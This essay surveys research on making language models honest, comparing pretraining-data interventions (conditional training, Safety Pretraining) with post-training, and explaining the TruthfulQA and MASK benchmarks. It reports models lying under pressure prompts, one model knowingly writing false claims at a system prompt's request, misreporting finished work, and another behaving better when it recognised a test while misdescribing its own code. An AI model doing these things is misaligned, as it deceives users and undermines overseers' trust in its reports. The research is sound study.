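# Can honesty be instilled in language models through pretraining data rather than fine-tuning?

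## What honesty means for a language model, and where training could put it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it to predict, piece by piece, a collection of documents drawn largely from the public internet. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant. This later stage is called post-training or, more loosely, fine-tuning, and it includes most attempts to make models honest. Some researchers think models would learn honesty better and retain it longer if the pretraining text had already prepared them for it. Whether they are right depends partly on what it means for a model to be honest.

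### Truth, belief and confidence

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated two properties that ordinary speech runs together. A truthful system states only what is true. An honest system states only what it believes. They added a name, undeluded, for a system that believes only what is true. With S standing for any statement:

$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$
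$$\text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$
$$\text{Undeluded}: \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

A model that is honest and free from delusion is also truthful. Truthfulness doesn't logically guarantee honesty, but in practice a truthful model is honest, because a model that repeatedly said things it disbelieved would have to be wrong about every one of them for its statements to be true. A model that believes nothing and says nothing meets all three conditions, so usefulness has to be a separate requirement.

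A lie is harder to define. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, follow the usual philosophical definition, under which a liar states something it believes to be false and intends the listener to accept it. Evans and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems without clear beliefs. They define an AI lie as a falsehood that some process has strongly selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no pressure towards truth.

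A person standing on the Moon could not see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, although many people think otherwise. A model's belief about this and its statement can combine in four ways.

| The statement is | Model believes | Model says | Truthful | Honest | A lie for Ren and colleagues | A lie for Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and believed | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
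| false but believed | yes | yes | no | yes | no | only if selected for the speaker's benefit |
| false and disbelieved | no | yes | no | no | yes, if meant to convince | only if selected for the speaker's benefit |
| true but disbelieved | yes | no | yes | no | yes, if meant to convince | no |

The bottom row looks odd, but it could occur if a travel magazine instructed a model to debunk every popular belief about China, and the model itself held a false popular belief about the Great Wall. The model would then tell readers the truth while believing it to be false. The other disputed row matters more for training. Evans and colleagues worried that if a developer rewards a falsehood and also punishes dishonesty, a system can earn the reward and avoid the punishment by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion, and it is one of their reasons for preferring a standard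 of truthfulness to one of honesty alone.

Calibration is about confidence. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being right, about 70% are right, and likewise at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A model with little knowledge can still be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low. A model's calibration shows in which questions it declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, includes a closed-book factual test that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p), so guessing beats abstaining on average only when p exceeds one half. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and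 had about the same net score. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, all of which could have been mistakes rather than lies.

### Belief, and how to test for lies

All of this assumes that a neural network has beliefs. Evans and colleagues took no firm position on how to ascribe them, but expected a good method to identify beliefs that predict what the system does wherever it acts competently, and that correspond in some natural way to the computations behind its behaviour. Ren and colleagues used a definition that can be tested from a model's answers alone. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, repeats it when asked again, and answers related questions consistently with it. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will also direct a traveller there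 from the south of France who wants to reach the capital. If a model's answers are inconsistent, then by this definition it has no belief on the matter and so cannot lie about it. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, so the claim that they have beliefs is easier to defend than the same claim about small models.

The test of comparing a model's statements with its beliefs is even harder to defend for a base model, meaning the model before post-training. A base model continues whatever text it receives. It may give one answer about the Great Wall in a passage that reads like an encyclopedia and another in a passage that reads like a hoax forum, and it isn't obvious which of the two counts as neutral. The test works best once a model has a settled role.

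TruthfulQA, the best-known test in this area, doesn't take a model's beliefs into account. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published it in 2021 as a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. A question about whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from space would fit. A grader compares each answer with the facts, so a model that answers yes loses the point whether it has absorbed the misconception or knows better. The score therefore measures resistance to popular misconceptions, which is worth measuring, particularly for models trained on web text, but it doesn't measure lying. Ren and colleagues recount that scores at first fell as models grew, because the bigger models repeated misconceptions more often, and then rose as models grew bigger still. It would be strange to attribute that pattern to models lying more and then less.

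MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) compares what a model states with what it believes. Each of its 1,500 items contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each item, a person wrote a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose. The tester runs that prompt once, then asks the model the question three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, the tester also asks two related questions to check that the belief is consistent. A second language model records which version of the proposition each reply asserts, and a program compares the records. A statement that doesn't match the belief counts as a lie. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no stable belief go into a separate category.

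Ren and colleagues checked the procedure by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic verdicts in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o about the answers it had just given, in a follow-up message meant to take it out of its role, and its admissions matched the verdicts in 83.6% of cases. Their definition requires an intent to deceive, but they did not check for it item by item. Instead, they tried to build it into the situations by leaving out obvious role-play and silly examples.

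In early 2025, Ren and colleagues listed rates of lying for ten prominent models, ranging from 26.6% of items for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These figures do not estimate how often a model lies in everyday use, because the people who wrote the prompts were trying to make several models of the time fail.

Scores have since risen considerably. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private items, scores each model by the percentage of items on which it did not lie. In October 2026, scores ranged from about 42 to 96, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95. The LessWrong post *smarter models lie less* points out that a model can raise its score by evading the question or by having no consistent beliefs to contradict. Scale Labs puts the share of such replies at roughly 25 to 35%. If that also holds for the top models, a model that scores 96 states its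 belief outright on only about two thirds of items.

Newer models don't always score higher. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview reached 95.4% on MASK. The later Mythos 5.1 did worse than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to a greater tendency to write what a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) asks for, including claims that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's written reasoning identifies the claim as false and the request as low-harm, and the model then complies. Such a statement clearly fits Ren and colleagues' definition, because it is false and disbelieved, provided that someone is meant to believe it. A reader may consider a hoax article written on request closer to ghostwriting, and the benchmark can't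 settle that question.

The same model was somewhat more honest about its own work than its predecessors. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that it less often claimed to have finished tasks it had not finished, and less often misreported the contents of files and messages. But its honesty under instruction declined, and its factual knowledge hardly changed. Anyone who says that a change of training data made a model "more honest" therefore has to specify which of these changed.

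### The stages of training

During pretraining the model works through documents one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to lower the next-token loss, which for a text of T tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

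The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next, whether or not they are true. Suppose that 70% of the documents containing the words "from the Moon, the Great Wall is" continue with "invisible" and the other 30% with "visible". If the model gives "invisible" the probability q, its expected loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. The model therefore predicts best by matching the split in its corpus, unless the context helps it tell which word will follow. If the misconception appears mostly in lists of amazing facts and the correction mostly in astronomy books, a model that can distinguish these kinds of document will predict better. Pretraining thus strongly rewards learning what different kinds of writers say, and more weakly and indirectly rewards learning which of them are right.

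Midtraining is a short, late part of the same process. It uses the same loss but a smaller selection of higher-quality text. Pretraining and midtraining together produce the base model.

Post-training uses different data from pretraining and usually a different objective. Developers train the model on example conversations, still with the next-token loss. They also collect comparisons between pairs of replies and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, they score replies the model produces and make high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic describes this order for Mythos 5.1, with pretraining followed by post-training towards an assistant that fits the values in a company document called Claude's constitution. The effect of post-training on honesty depends on what it rewards. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that using reinforcement learning to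 maximise clicks on headlines or advertisements could produce falsehoods optimised to attract clicks, perhaps without the developer's knowledge.

Somebody who wants to act earlier than that can remove text, mark text or add text. All three fit into one formula if each document d gets a weight w and, optionally, a label c in front:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{d} w_d \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{d,t} \mid c_d, x_{d,1}, \ldots, x_{d,t-1})$$

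Removing a document, or filtering, sets its weight in training to zero. Marking keeps the document but puts a control token before it, a special symbol that marks what kind of text follows. In conditional training, the developer later prompts the finished model with the token for good text. Adding means writing new documents, often with another language model, or upsampling, which gives more weight to a kind of text already in the data.

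These tools can change what a model believes without changing how honest it is. If a developer filters out every page claiming that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the model will probably hold a more accurate belief about the Great Wall, but it won't learn what to say when it knows the answer and an instruction favors a different one. If the developer instead filtered out the pages that correct this claim, the model would be wrong about the Great Wall but honest in repeating what it believed. To change honesty itself, the altered text has to bear on whether speakers say what they believe, which is much harder to see in a document than whether its facts are right.

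Some evidence suggests that no amount of ordinary pretraining supplies that link. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). They took this to mean that honesty scores depend heavily on design decisions and fine-tuning. But in a later comparison, reported in *smarter models lie less*, MASK scores rose with general ability, correlating at 0.52 and 0.47 with two tests and only weakly, at 0.15, with a third. Neither comparison isolates the effect of pretraining, because more capable models also tend to have had more careful post-training. Neither includes a model whose developers altered its pretraining data to promote honesty, which is the approach in question.

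### What "more durable" would have to mean

The claim for pretraining is usually that honesty instilled early would last, and "last" can mean at least three things.

Instilling honesty through pretraining can mean producing an honest tendency that survives ordinary post-training. To test this, researchers can give the same assistant training to two base models, one pretrained on an altered corpus and one on the unaltered corpus, and check whether they still differ in honesty. If they don't, the honest tendency may have worn off, or post-training may have made the other model equally honest, in which case the only loss is the expense of altering the corpus.

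A more demanding sense requires honesty to survive later training towards another goal. The new task might be unrelated to honesty, or it might reward falsehoods, as selling a product might. Durability is measured by how much of this training it takes to undo the honest behaviour. A fair comparison is a model that learned honesty in post-training and starts from the same honesty score. Without that comparison, an experiment can show that honesty instilled in pretraining is durable, but not that it is more durable than honesty learned in post-training.

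Honesty can also last in the sense of holding in unfamiliar situations, without any change to the model itself. A model may be honest in conversations like those it was trained on but dishonest in long tasks with tools, or honest only when it thinks it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early, tentative results which suggest that the effect of apparent testing can be large. In a programming environment built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the preceding version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). Taking a shortcut is not lying, although peralice also found runs in which Fable 5.2 misdescribed what its own code did. A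 model might likewise score well on any honesty test only because it recognises the test, whichever stage of training is credited with its honesty.

There are three competing views on where honesty should come from. One is that a model should learn the difference between good and bad text from the start of pretraining. Another is that the base model can already imitate honest speakers, and post-training only has to select them. The third is that models should be trained on a different kind of data, which records who said what and leaves the model to predict what is true. These views differ on whether anyone can label honesty across a whole corpus, whether such labels affect how models behave, how serious the downsides of filtering are, and how much of what a model learns in pretraining remains after post-training.

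## The case for pretraining: teach the difference between good and bad text from the start

Ordinary pretraining gives a model as much credit for predicting an insult or a swindle as for predicting a careful explanation. Post-training then has to teach the model not to write some of what it has just learned to write. People who want to change pretraining think the early habits persist beneath the later ones, and that it would be better to teach the model which text is good and which is bad while it is still learning to write.

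Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this view experimentally in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They noted that large models retain their training data even while learning new tasks, and that this tendency grows stronger with size. Bad habits would then be hardest to remove from the most capable models. Post-training is also short, and the instruction-tuning runs they cite used only 0.2% to 1.6% of the training budget. In an Alignment Forum post of the same title, they proposed the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which holds that it is easier to learn good behaviour than to forget bad behaviour. They called their evidence for it circumstantial, because post-training actively rewards a model for dropping the old behaviour and it was unclear whether larger models would still resist under that pressure.

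Korbak and colleagues wanted to keep bad text in the corpus and label it. They thought that deleting all of it would reduce the model's abilities too much, and that a less varied corpus could make the model less robust. A model trained on many labelled insults can recognise one in a user's message, and it has also learned that insults belong to a kind of text it will not be asked to produce. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues more generally that researchers should look for ways to modify pretraining itself, because finetuning often fails to make a model robustly safe.

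### Six objectives for scored text

Korbak and colleagues split each document $x$ into segments (sentences of prose or lines of code) and scored each segment with an automatic scorer $R$, where a higher score means more acceptable text. They then trained models of the same design with six different objectives. Each formula below gives the quantity to be maximised for one document, where $x^i$ is its i-th segment and $x^{<i}$ is everything before that segment.

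Plain likelihood is ordinary pretraining, and it ignores the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}(x) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Filtering uses the same expression but keeps only documents whose average score exceeds a threshold t. Korbak and colleagues trained on these documents several times so that the filtered model processed as many tokens as the others.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}(x) & \text{if the average of } R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

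Conditional training keeps every document and puts a control token $c^i$ in front of each segment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(c^i, x^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}), \qquad c^i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \geq t \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The technique was several years old. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes a model from 2019 called CTRL, whose developers put a reserved token before each training example to show which collection it came from, such as Wikipedia or Project Gutenberg. A user could then ask for text in the manner of that collection. Korbak and colleagues marked quality instead of origin, and found that the method worked substantially better when they marked single segments. With the two tokens written as GOOD and BAD, a passage of training text might look like this:

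> GOOD The council will vote on the bus lane in May. BAD Only an idiot would oppose it. BAD Most of the shops on the street have already replied.

The third sentence is harmless, but it could still carry the BAD token because Korbak and colleagues tended to set cautious thresholds. They explained under their forum post that only about the safest 5% of sentences counted as good, so "bad" meant little more than "not among the safest". To generate text from the finished model, they began with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero.

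Unlikelihood training treats acceptable segments in the ordinary way. In the others it lowers the probability of each token $x^i_j$ that actually occurred, with a coefficient α to control how hard it pushes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlike}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\leq t}\ \sum_j \log\left(1 - p_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\right)$$

The remaining two methods come from reinforcement learning and have no threshold. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution by a weight that grows with its score:

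$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{R(x^i)}{\beta}\right) \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

The value of β determines how gentle this is. In the toxicity runs, β was 1 and the score was minus the probability that a sentence is toxic. A sentence scored as certainly toxic therefore still had a weight of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, compared with 1 for a certainly clean one, so the model still learned to write it, but more slowly.

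Advantage-weighted regression asks whether a segment scored better than expected. The model learns a second output V, its running estimate of the score, and the weight depends on the difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \exp\left(\frac{R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)}{\beta}\right) \log p_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j}) - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \left(V_\theta(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\right)^2$$

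The last term trains the estimate itself.

### What the good token does

In a doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, described conditional training as an application of Bayes' rule. A model that has learned the marked corpus perfectly would, after the good token, produce a text x with probability

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

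Here p(x) is how common the text is in the corpus, and p(good | x) is the chance that the scorer would mark it good. The token reweights what people have already written. It makes approved text more common and the rest rarer, and it can't produce anything to which the corpus gives no probability at all. (A real network only approximates the formula, so it may generalise somewhat beyond it.)

Suppose 70% of the relevant documents in the corpus continue "from the Moon, the Great Wall is" with "invisible" and 30% with "visible". A toxicity scorer gives both versions the same p(good | x), so after the good token the model still gives the false answer 30% of the time. Suppose instead that an accuracy scorer labels 90% of the "invisible" sentences as good, along with 20% of the "visible" ones by mistake. Correct sentences labeled good then make up 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the total, and false ones 0.3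 × 0.2 = 0.06. After the good token, the model now answers correctly 0.63/0.69, or about 91%, of the time, and the remaining 9% of answers are wrong because of the false sentences the scorer mislabeled.

The formula also explains why Korbak and colleagues preferred marking bad text to deleting it. Filtering targets roughly the same distribution of approved text, but the model learns from that text alone. A conditionally trained model has to predict both approved and unapproved text, so it can learn about language and the world from the whole corpus. The token determines only which part of that knowledge appears in its output.

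Korbak saw another advantage in starting from human text. Nobody can be sure they have specified the right reward, and a system that maximises a slightly wrong one may do things no human would think of. A model that stays close to what people write is less likely to do such things.

### What the experiment found

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. GPT-3, which they used as a point of comparison, has 175 billion parameters. They ran three tasks. In the two that used general text, a classifier of offensive comments scored toxicity, and a detector counted personal data such as names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers. In the third, which used Python files, a checker counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide.

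Korbak and colleagues open their paper with a list of undesirable content that starts with falsehoods, but none of their three tasks concerns truth or honesty. A lie can look exactly like a sincere statement, so it is harder to detect from the text alone than a phone number or a badly spaced line of code.

They had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt, then scored the texts with the task's scorer. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for plain likelihood and 0.0011 for conditional training, about thirteen times lower. The conditional training score was still falling when training ended. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for personal data or code. The two weighted methods did poorly throughout, as expected given how much weight they leave on bad text.

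Training and testing used the same scorer. By Bayes' rule, conditional training steers the model toward text the scorer rates as good, including text it rates wrongly. If the toxicity classifier misses a certain kind of sneer, the model can still produce it after the good token, and the test won't detect it. This may be a small problem for toxicity, since the classifier is reasonably accurate. A scorer for deceit would probably miss more, so a similar result would be weaker evidence that the training worked.

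Korbak and colleagues also attacked their models by having InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, write prompts meant to draw out bad text. They tried these prompts on the target model and gave InstructGPT the most successful ones as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, conditional training still beat plain likelihood by up to an order of magnitude on toxicity and personal data. But scores for bad text kept rising under every method, so a more persistent attacker would have got further.

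Results on the single worst prompts are more mixed than the averages. Each model's worst prompt for toxicity drew replies with an average score of 0.96 from the plain model and 0.16 from the conditional model. But the conditional model did worse than the plain model on personal data (0.058 against 0.036) and code style (0.71 against 0.41). Its worst prompt for personal data was a list of e-mail addresses, which it apparently continued with more addresses. A good token at the start of a text evidently doesn't always outweigh a strong pattern in the prompt that follows it.

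To check whether the models lost ability, the researchers measured how far their predictions diverged from those of GPT-3 or, for the Python task, a similar code model. Models trained with filtering diverged most on the personal data and code tasks. The researchers also finetuned and tested each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average GLUE scores were as follows.

| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
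|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the differences in the second column are small by comparison, and conditional training barely reduced performance in either column. It did less well at writing working programs, where every method fell behind plain likelihood training except filtering, which caught up when the model had a hundred attempts at each problem. Text generated after the good token was also somewhat less varied, as expected of a model limited to the safest few per cent of its training text.

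### Early feedback against late feedback

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether it matters when feedback begins. They took plain models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and switched them to the scored objectives for the rest. On personal data, conditional training from the start reached a score of 0.0013. Introducing it for the last 50% of the tokens gave 0.0018, and for the last 10%, 0.0023. (Korbak and colleagues report that the last model received feedback on 3.3 billion tokens, but that is the length of the whole run. Their own description of the experiment gives about 300 million.) The gap in resistance to attack was wider. A model with feedback throughout needed ten rounds of attacks on personal data to become as bad as a late-feedback model was after one.

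This is the main evidence for the Fresh Start Hypothesis, but it may reflect the amount of feedback rather than its timing. The model with feedback from the start also received two or ten times as much of it, and Korbak and colleagues themselves concluded that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback a model receives. Separating order from quantity would require giving two models equal amounts of feedback, one early and one late. An appendix to the paper plots such a pair for toxicity, including a model that got conditional training first and plain training afterwards, but gives no numbers. The main text compares models by when feedback begins, which leaves open whether its effect would survive later training on something else.

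The late feedback was also not much like the post-training of a modern assistant, because the researchers left out reinforcement learning after failing to get competitive results from it. In their forum post, they doubted that pretraining with feedback would ever produce a usable assistant as efficiently as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but suggested that it might reduce the amount of such training needed. When a LessWrong reader asked whether the results of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* would hold for models with billions of parameters, the researchers said they were not sure.

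Google soon used the method at industrial scale in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023. Only a fraction of the pretraining text included control tokens for toxicity, and Korbak and colleagues report that the results were good. Marking only part of a corpus costs less, so a developer can use a slower and more careful scorer.

### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took the argument further in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their slogan was that alignment is not unlearning, meaning that post-training suppresses or redirects what a model learned from bad text without removing it. They combined four interventions.

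They began by scoring web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, using two classifiers and keeping the higher score so that they would miss few harmful documents. A language model then rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain what is wrong with the content, producing about 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a dialogue in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows. For documents with scores of 4 and 5, they generated conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, then turned those conversations into moral education articles.

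The fourth intervention was a control token. They inserted a warning token at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. A model trained this way learns to give the token a higher probability when the text turns harmful. As the model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and checks how probable the warning token would be as the next word of each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and chooses among the rest in the usual way. SafeBeam can therefore detect harmful text at any point during generation, whereas Korbak and colleagues used their control token to request good text at the outset.

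Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Before any post-training, it was 44% for an ordinary base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. All the models then went through almost the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal, and all had low rates afterward. The difference reappeared when the researchers finetuned the models again on school mathematics problems with no harmful content. The ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled. The table shows the rates after this step as they added interventions one at a time.

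| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics finetuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Average scores on general benchmarks hardly moved, from 42.8% for raw text to 42.9% with all the rewritten and added data.

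The second row counts most against relying on filtering alone. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that the model had never seen harmful text and so had not learned how to respond to it. They also credit moral education with the largest improvement, but their own figures don't support this. Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, though adding them in a different order might have changed these amounts.

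This is a better test of the Fresh Start Hypothesis than the one from 2023. Two base models received nearly identical post-training and then some unrelated training, and the one pretrained on the altered corpus kept its behaviour much better. When Maini and colleagues introduced the warning token only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics problems was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the token was present from pretraining. They take this as proof that the token has to come early. But the 8% appears to come from a model trained with the complete recipe, including rewritten text and refusals, while the other model had standard pretraining, so the token's timing may explain only part of the gap.

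Later work found that starting at the first token is not always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, kept the interventions and model size the same but varied when the altered data entered a run of 600 billion tokens. Before that point, the model read only safe text. With SafeBeam, starting at the first token worked best, presumably because the alarm depends on a well-learned link between the tag and harmful content. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the interventions began after 20% or 60% of the run, and after mathematics finetuning, a start at about 20% worked best. Models that started earlier saw more of the safety data but were not always safer, which suggests that timing matters separately from quantity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds documents about AI conduct,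 also found that timing matters, since a small amount of this data near the end of base-model training can match ten times as much spread over the whole run.

Others doubt that clean data is enough at any stage of training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can pick up unsafe behaviour from text that looks harmless, and proposes inserting short reflections on safety between the sentences of the corpus. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, this substantially reduced the success of attacks, including attacks by finetuning. The method still aims to teach the difference between good and bad text during pretraining, but the labels are now reflections that the model learns to write about its own text.

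### From safety to honesty

All these experiments concern offensive, private or harmful text. The refusals that Maini and colleagues generated cover requests for fraud, deception and disinformation, but refusing to help a user deceive someone else is different from saying what one believes.

The online essay *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* makes the boldest case for closing that gap with the same tools. Its author wants a classifier to add a deceit token to every sentence in the corpus in which a writer deceives or recommends deceit. Developers would then block that token when the model writes, but could first check its probability to see how close the model had come to deceiving. The author argues that this is easier than detecting lies by a superhuman machine, because the classifier only has to catch people who wrote long ago and weren't trying to fool it.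 The essay acknowledges that the method covers only deceit that resembles the human kind, that classifiers are vulnerable to deliberate attack, and that every change of definition requires another pretraining run. It also assumes that deceit can be recognised from the text, and the three tasks of 2023 offer no evidence on that.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the nearest thing to a test on truthfulness. It replaced next-token prediction with a kind of reinforcement learning on ordinary documents. At each step, a 1.4-billion-parameter model read the beginning of a passage and wrote 16 versions of the next 128 tokens. A much larger model scored each version for general quality and for factuality, giving 1 for no factual error, 0.5 for a possible error and 0 for a definite one. Training then made the best version more likely and the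 worst less likely. The average score across several factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, while ordinary training on the same corpus reached 44.0.

Some of that gain may reflect the judge's preferences, because the same large model also graded most of the tests. On the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, the model's accuracy at picking the single true answer rose from 22.4% to 27.7%, a real but much smaller improvement. The experiment also began from a model that had already been pretrained in the normal way. Tan and colleagues did train models from scratch with their method, but only for safety, so the factuality result is closer to midtraining than to pretraining from scratch. They instructed the judge to treat the original human text as accurate, which is reasonable for most documents but not for a page that repeats the myth about the Great Wall.

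They found that training models for safety did not make them more factual, and training them for factuality did not make them safer. The Bayes formula predicts this when the scorer rates "visible" and "invisible" equally. A thirteenfold drop in toxicity, or an attack success rate of 8%, is therefore no reason to expect a model to be more truthful, let alone more honest.

At the end of the thesis, Korbak listed truthfulness and honesty among the open problems and suspected that they need a different kind of objective. Every method in the 2023 study scores one piece of text at a time, but calibration is a property of many answers and cannot be scored from a single sentence. Korbak suggested giving feedback on a whole distribution of answers at once, which is not possible by labeling each sentence with a good or bad token.

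## The case for post-training: the base model already contains honest speakers, and later training selects them

The public internet includes writing by both astronomers and hoaxers, and a model that has learned to predict both can write like either. Some researchers conclude that ordinary pretraining already teaches a model to write like an honest speaker, and that the finished assistant's honesty depends on which speakers it imitates. Their argument has four steps.

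1. To predict text well, a base model has to learn many personas, meaning kinds of speaker it can imitate, and some of them are truthful.
2. Truthful speakers have enough in common for the model to represent them as one kind, whatever they are talking about.
3. Since the model already has this kind of speaker, a little further training is enough to make it the default.
4. Developers should therefore teach honesty in post-training, where they choose how the assistant behaves.

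Few people dispute that base models can imitate many speakers. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested whether truthful speakers form a single kind and how much training it takes to select them.

### Selecting a truthful speaker

Joshi and colleagues treated a corpus as the work of many agents, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site, each with its own beliefs and style. Similar agents share a persona. In their notation, a persona λ makes some agents θ more likely, and an agent makes some texts x more likely:

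$$\theta_{\text{agent}} \sim p(\cdot \mid \lambda_{\text{persona}}), \qquad x \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta_{\text{agent}})$$

No agent is right about everything, so a model can form a general notion of truth only by linking agents who are right about different things. It might link them because they all write formally or agree on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues counted a statement as truthful if it matched what most experts in the field accept. They excluded falsehoods that a model makes up without any source in its training data.

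Their main experiment used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and the misconception questions from TruthfulQA. They fine-tuned one copy on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and another on false answers, then tested both on the remaining 164. The facts in the training questions didn't help with the test questions. For example, learning that blood type doesn't determine personality doesn't help a model judge whether a day's weather reflects the climate. As controls, they fine-tuned further copies on ordinary questions from two other collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, and its last column covers 83 misconceptions from a separate collection.

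| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The controls make it unlikely that Alpaca improved just by practising question answering. Truthfulness also rose in categories of question that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the data, fewer than 200 questions, worked as well as using four fifths. Without fine-tuning, 20 examples in the prompt also raised truthfulness substantially, though ten did not.

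In a related test, Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using only the model's internal activity while it processed the question, before it began to answer. The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%. That is modest but better than guessing, and the result held in five of the six largest question categories.

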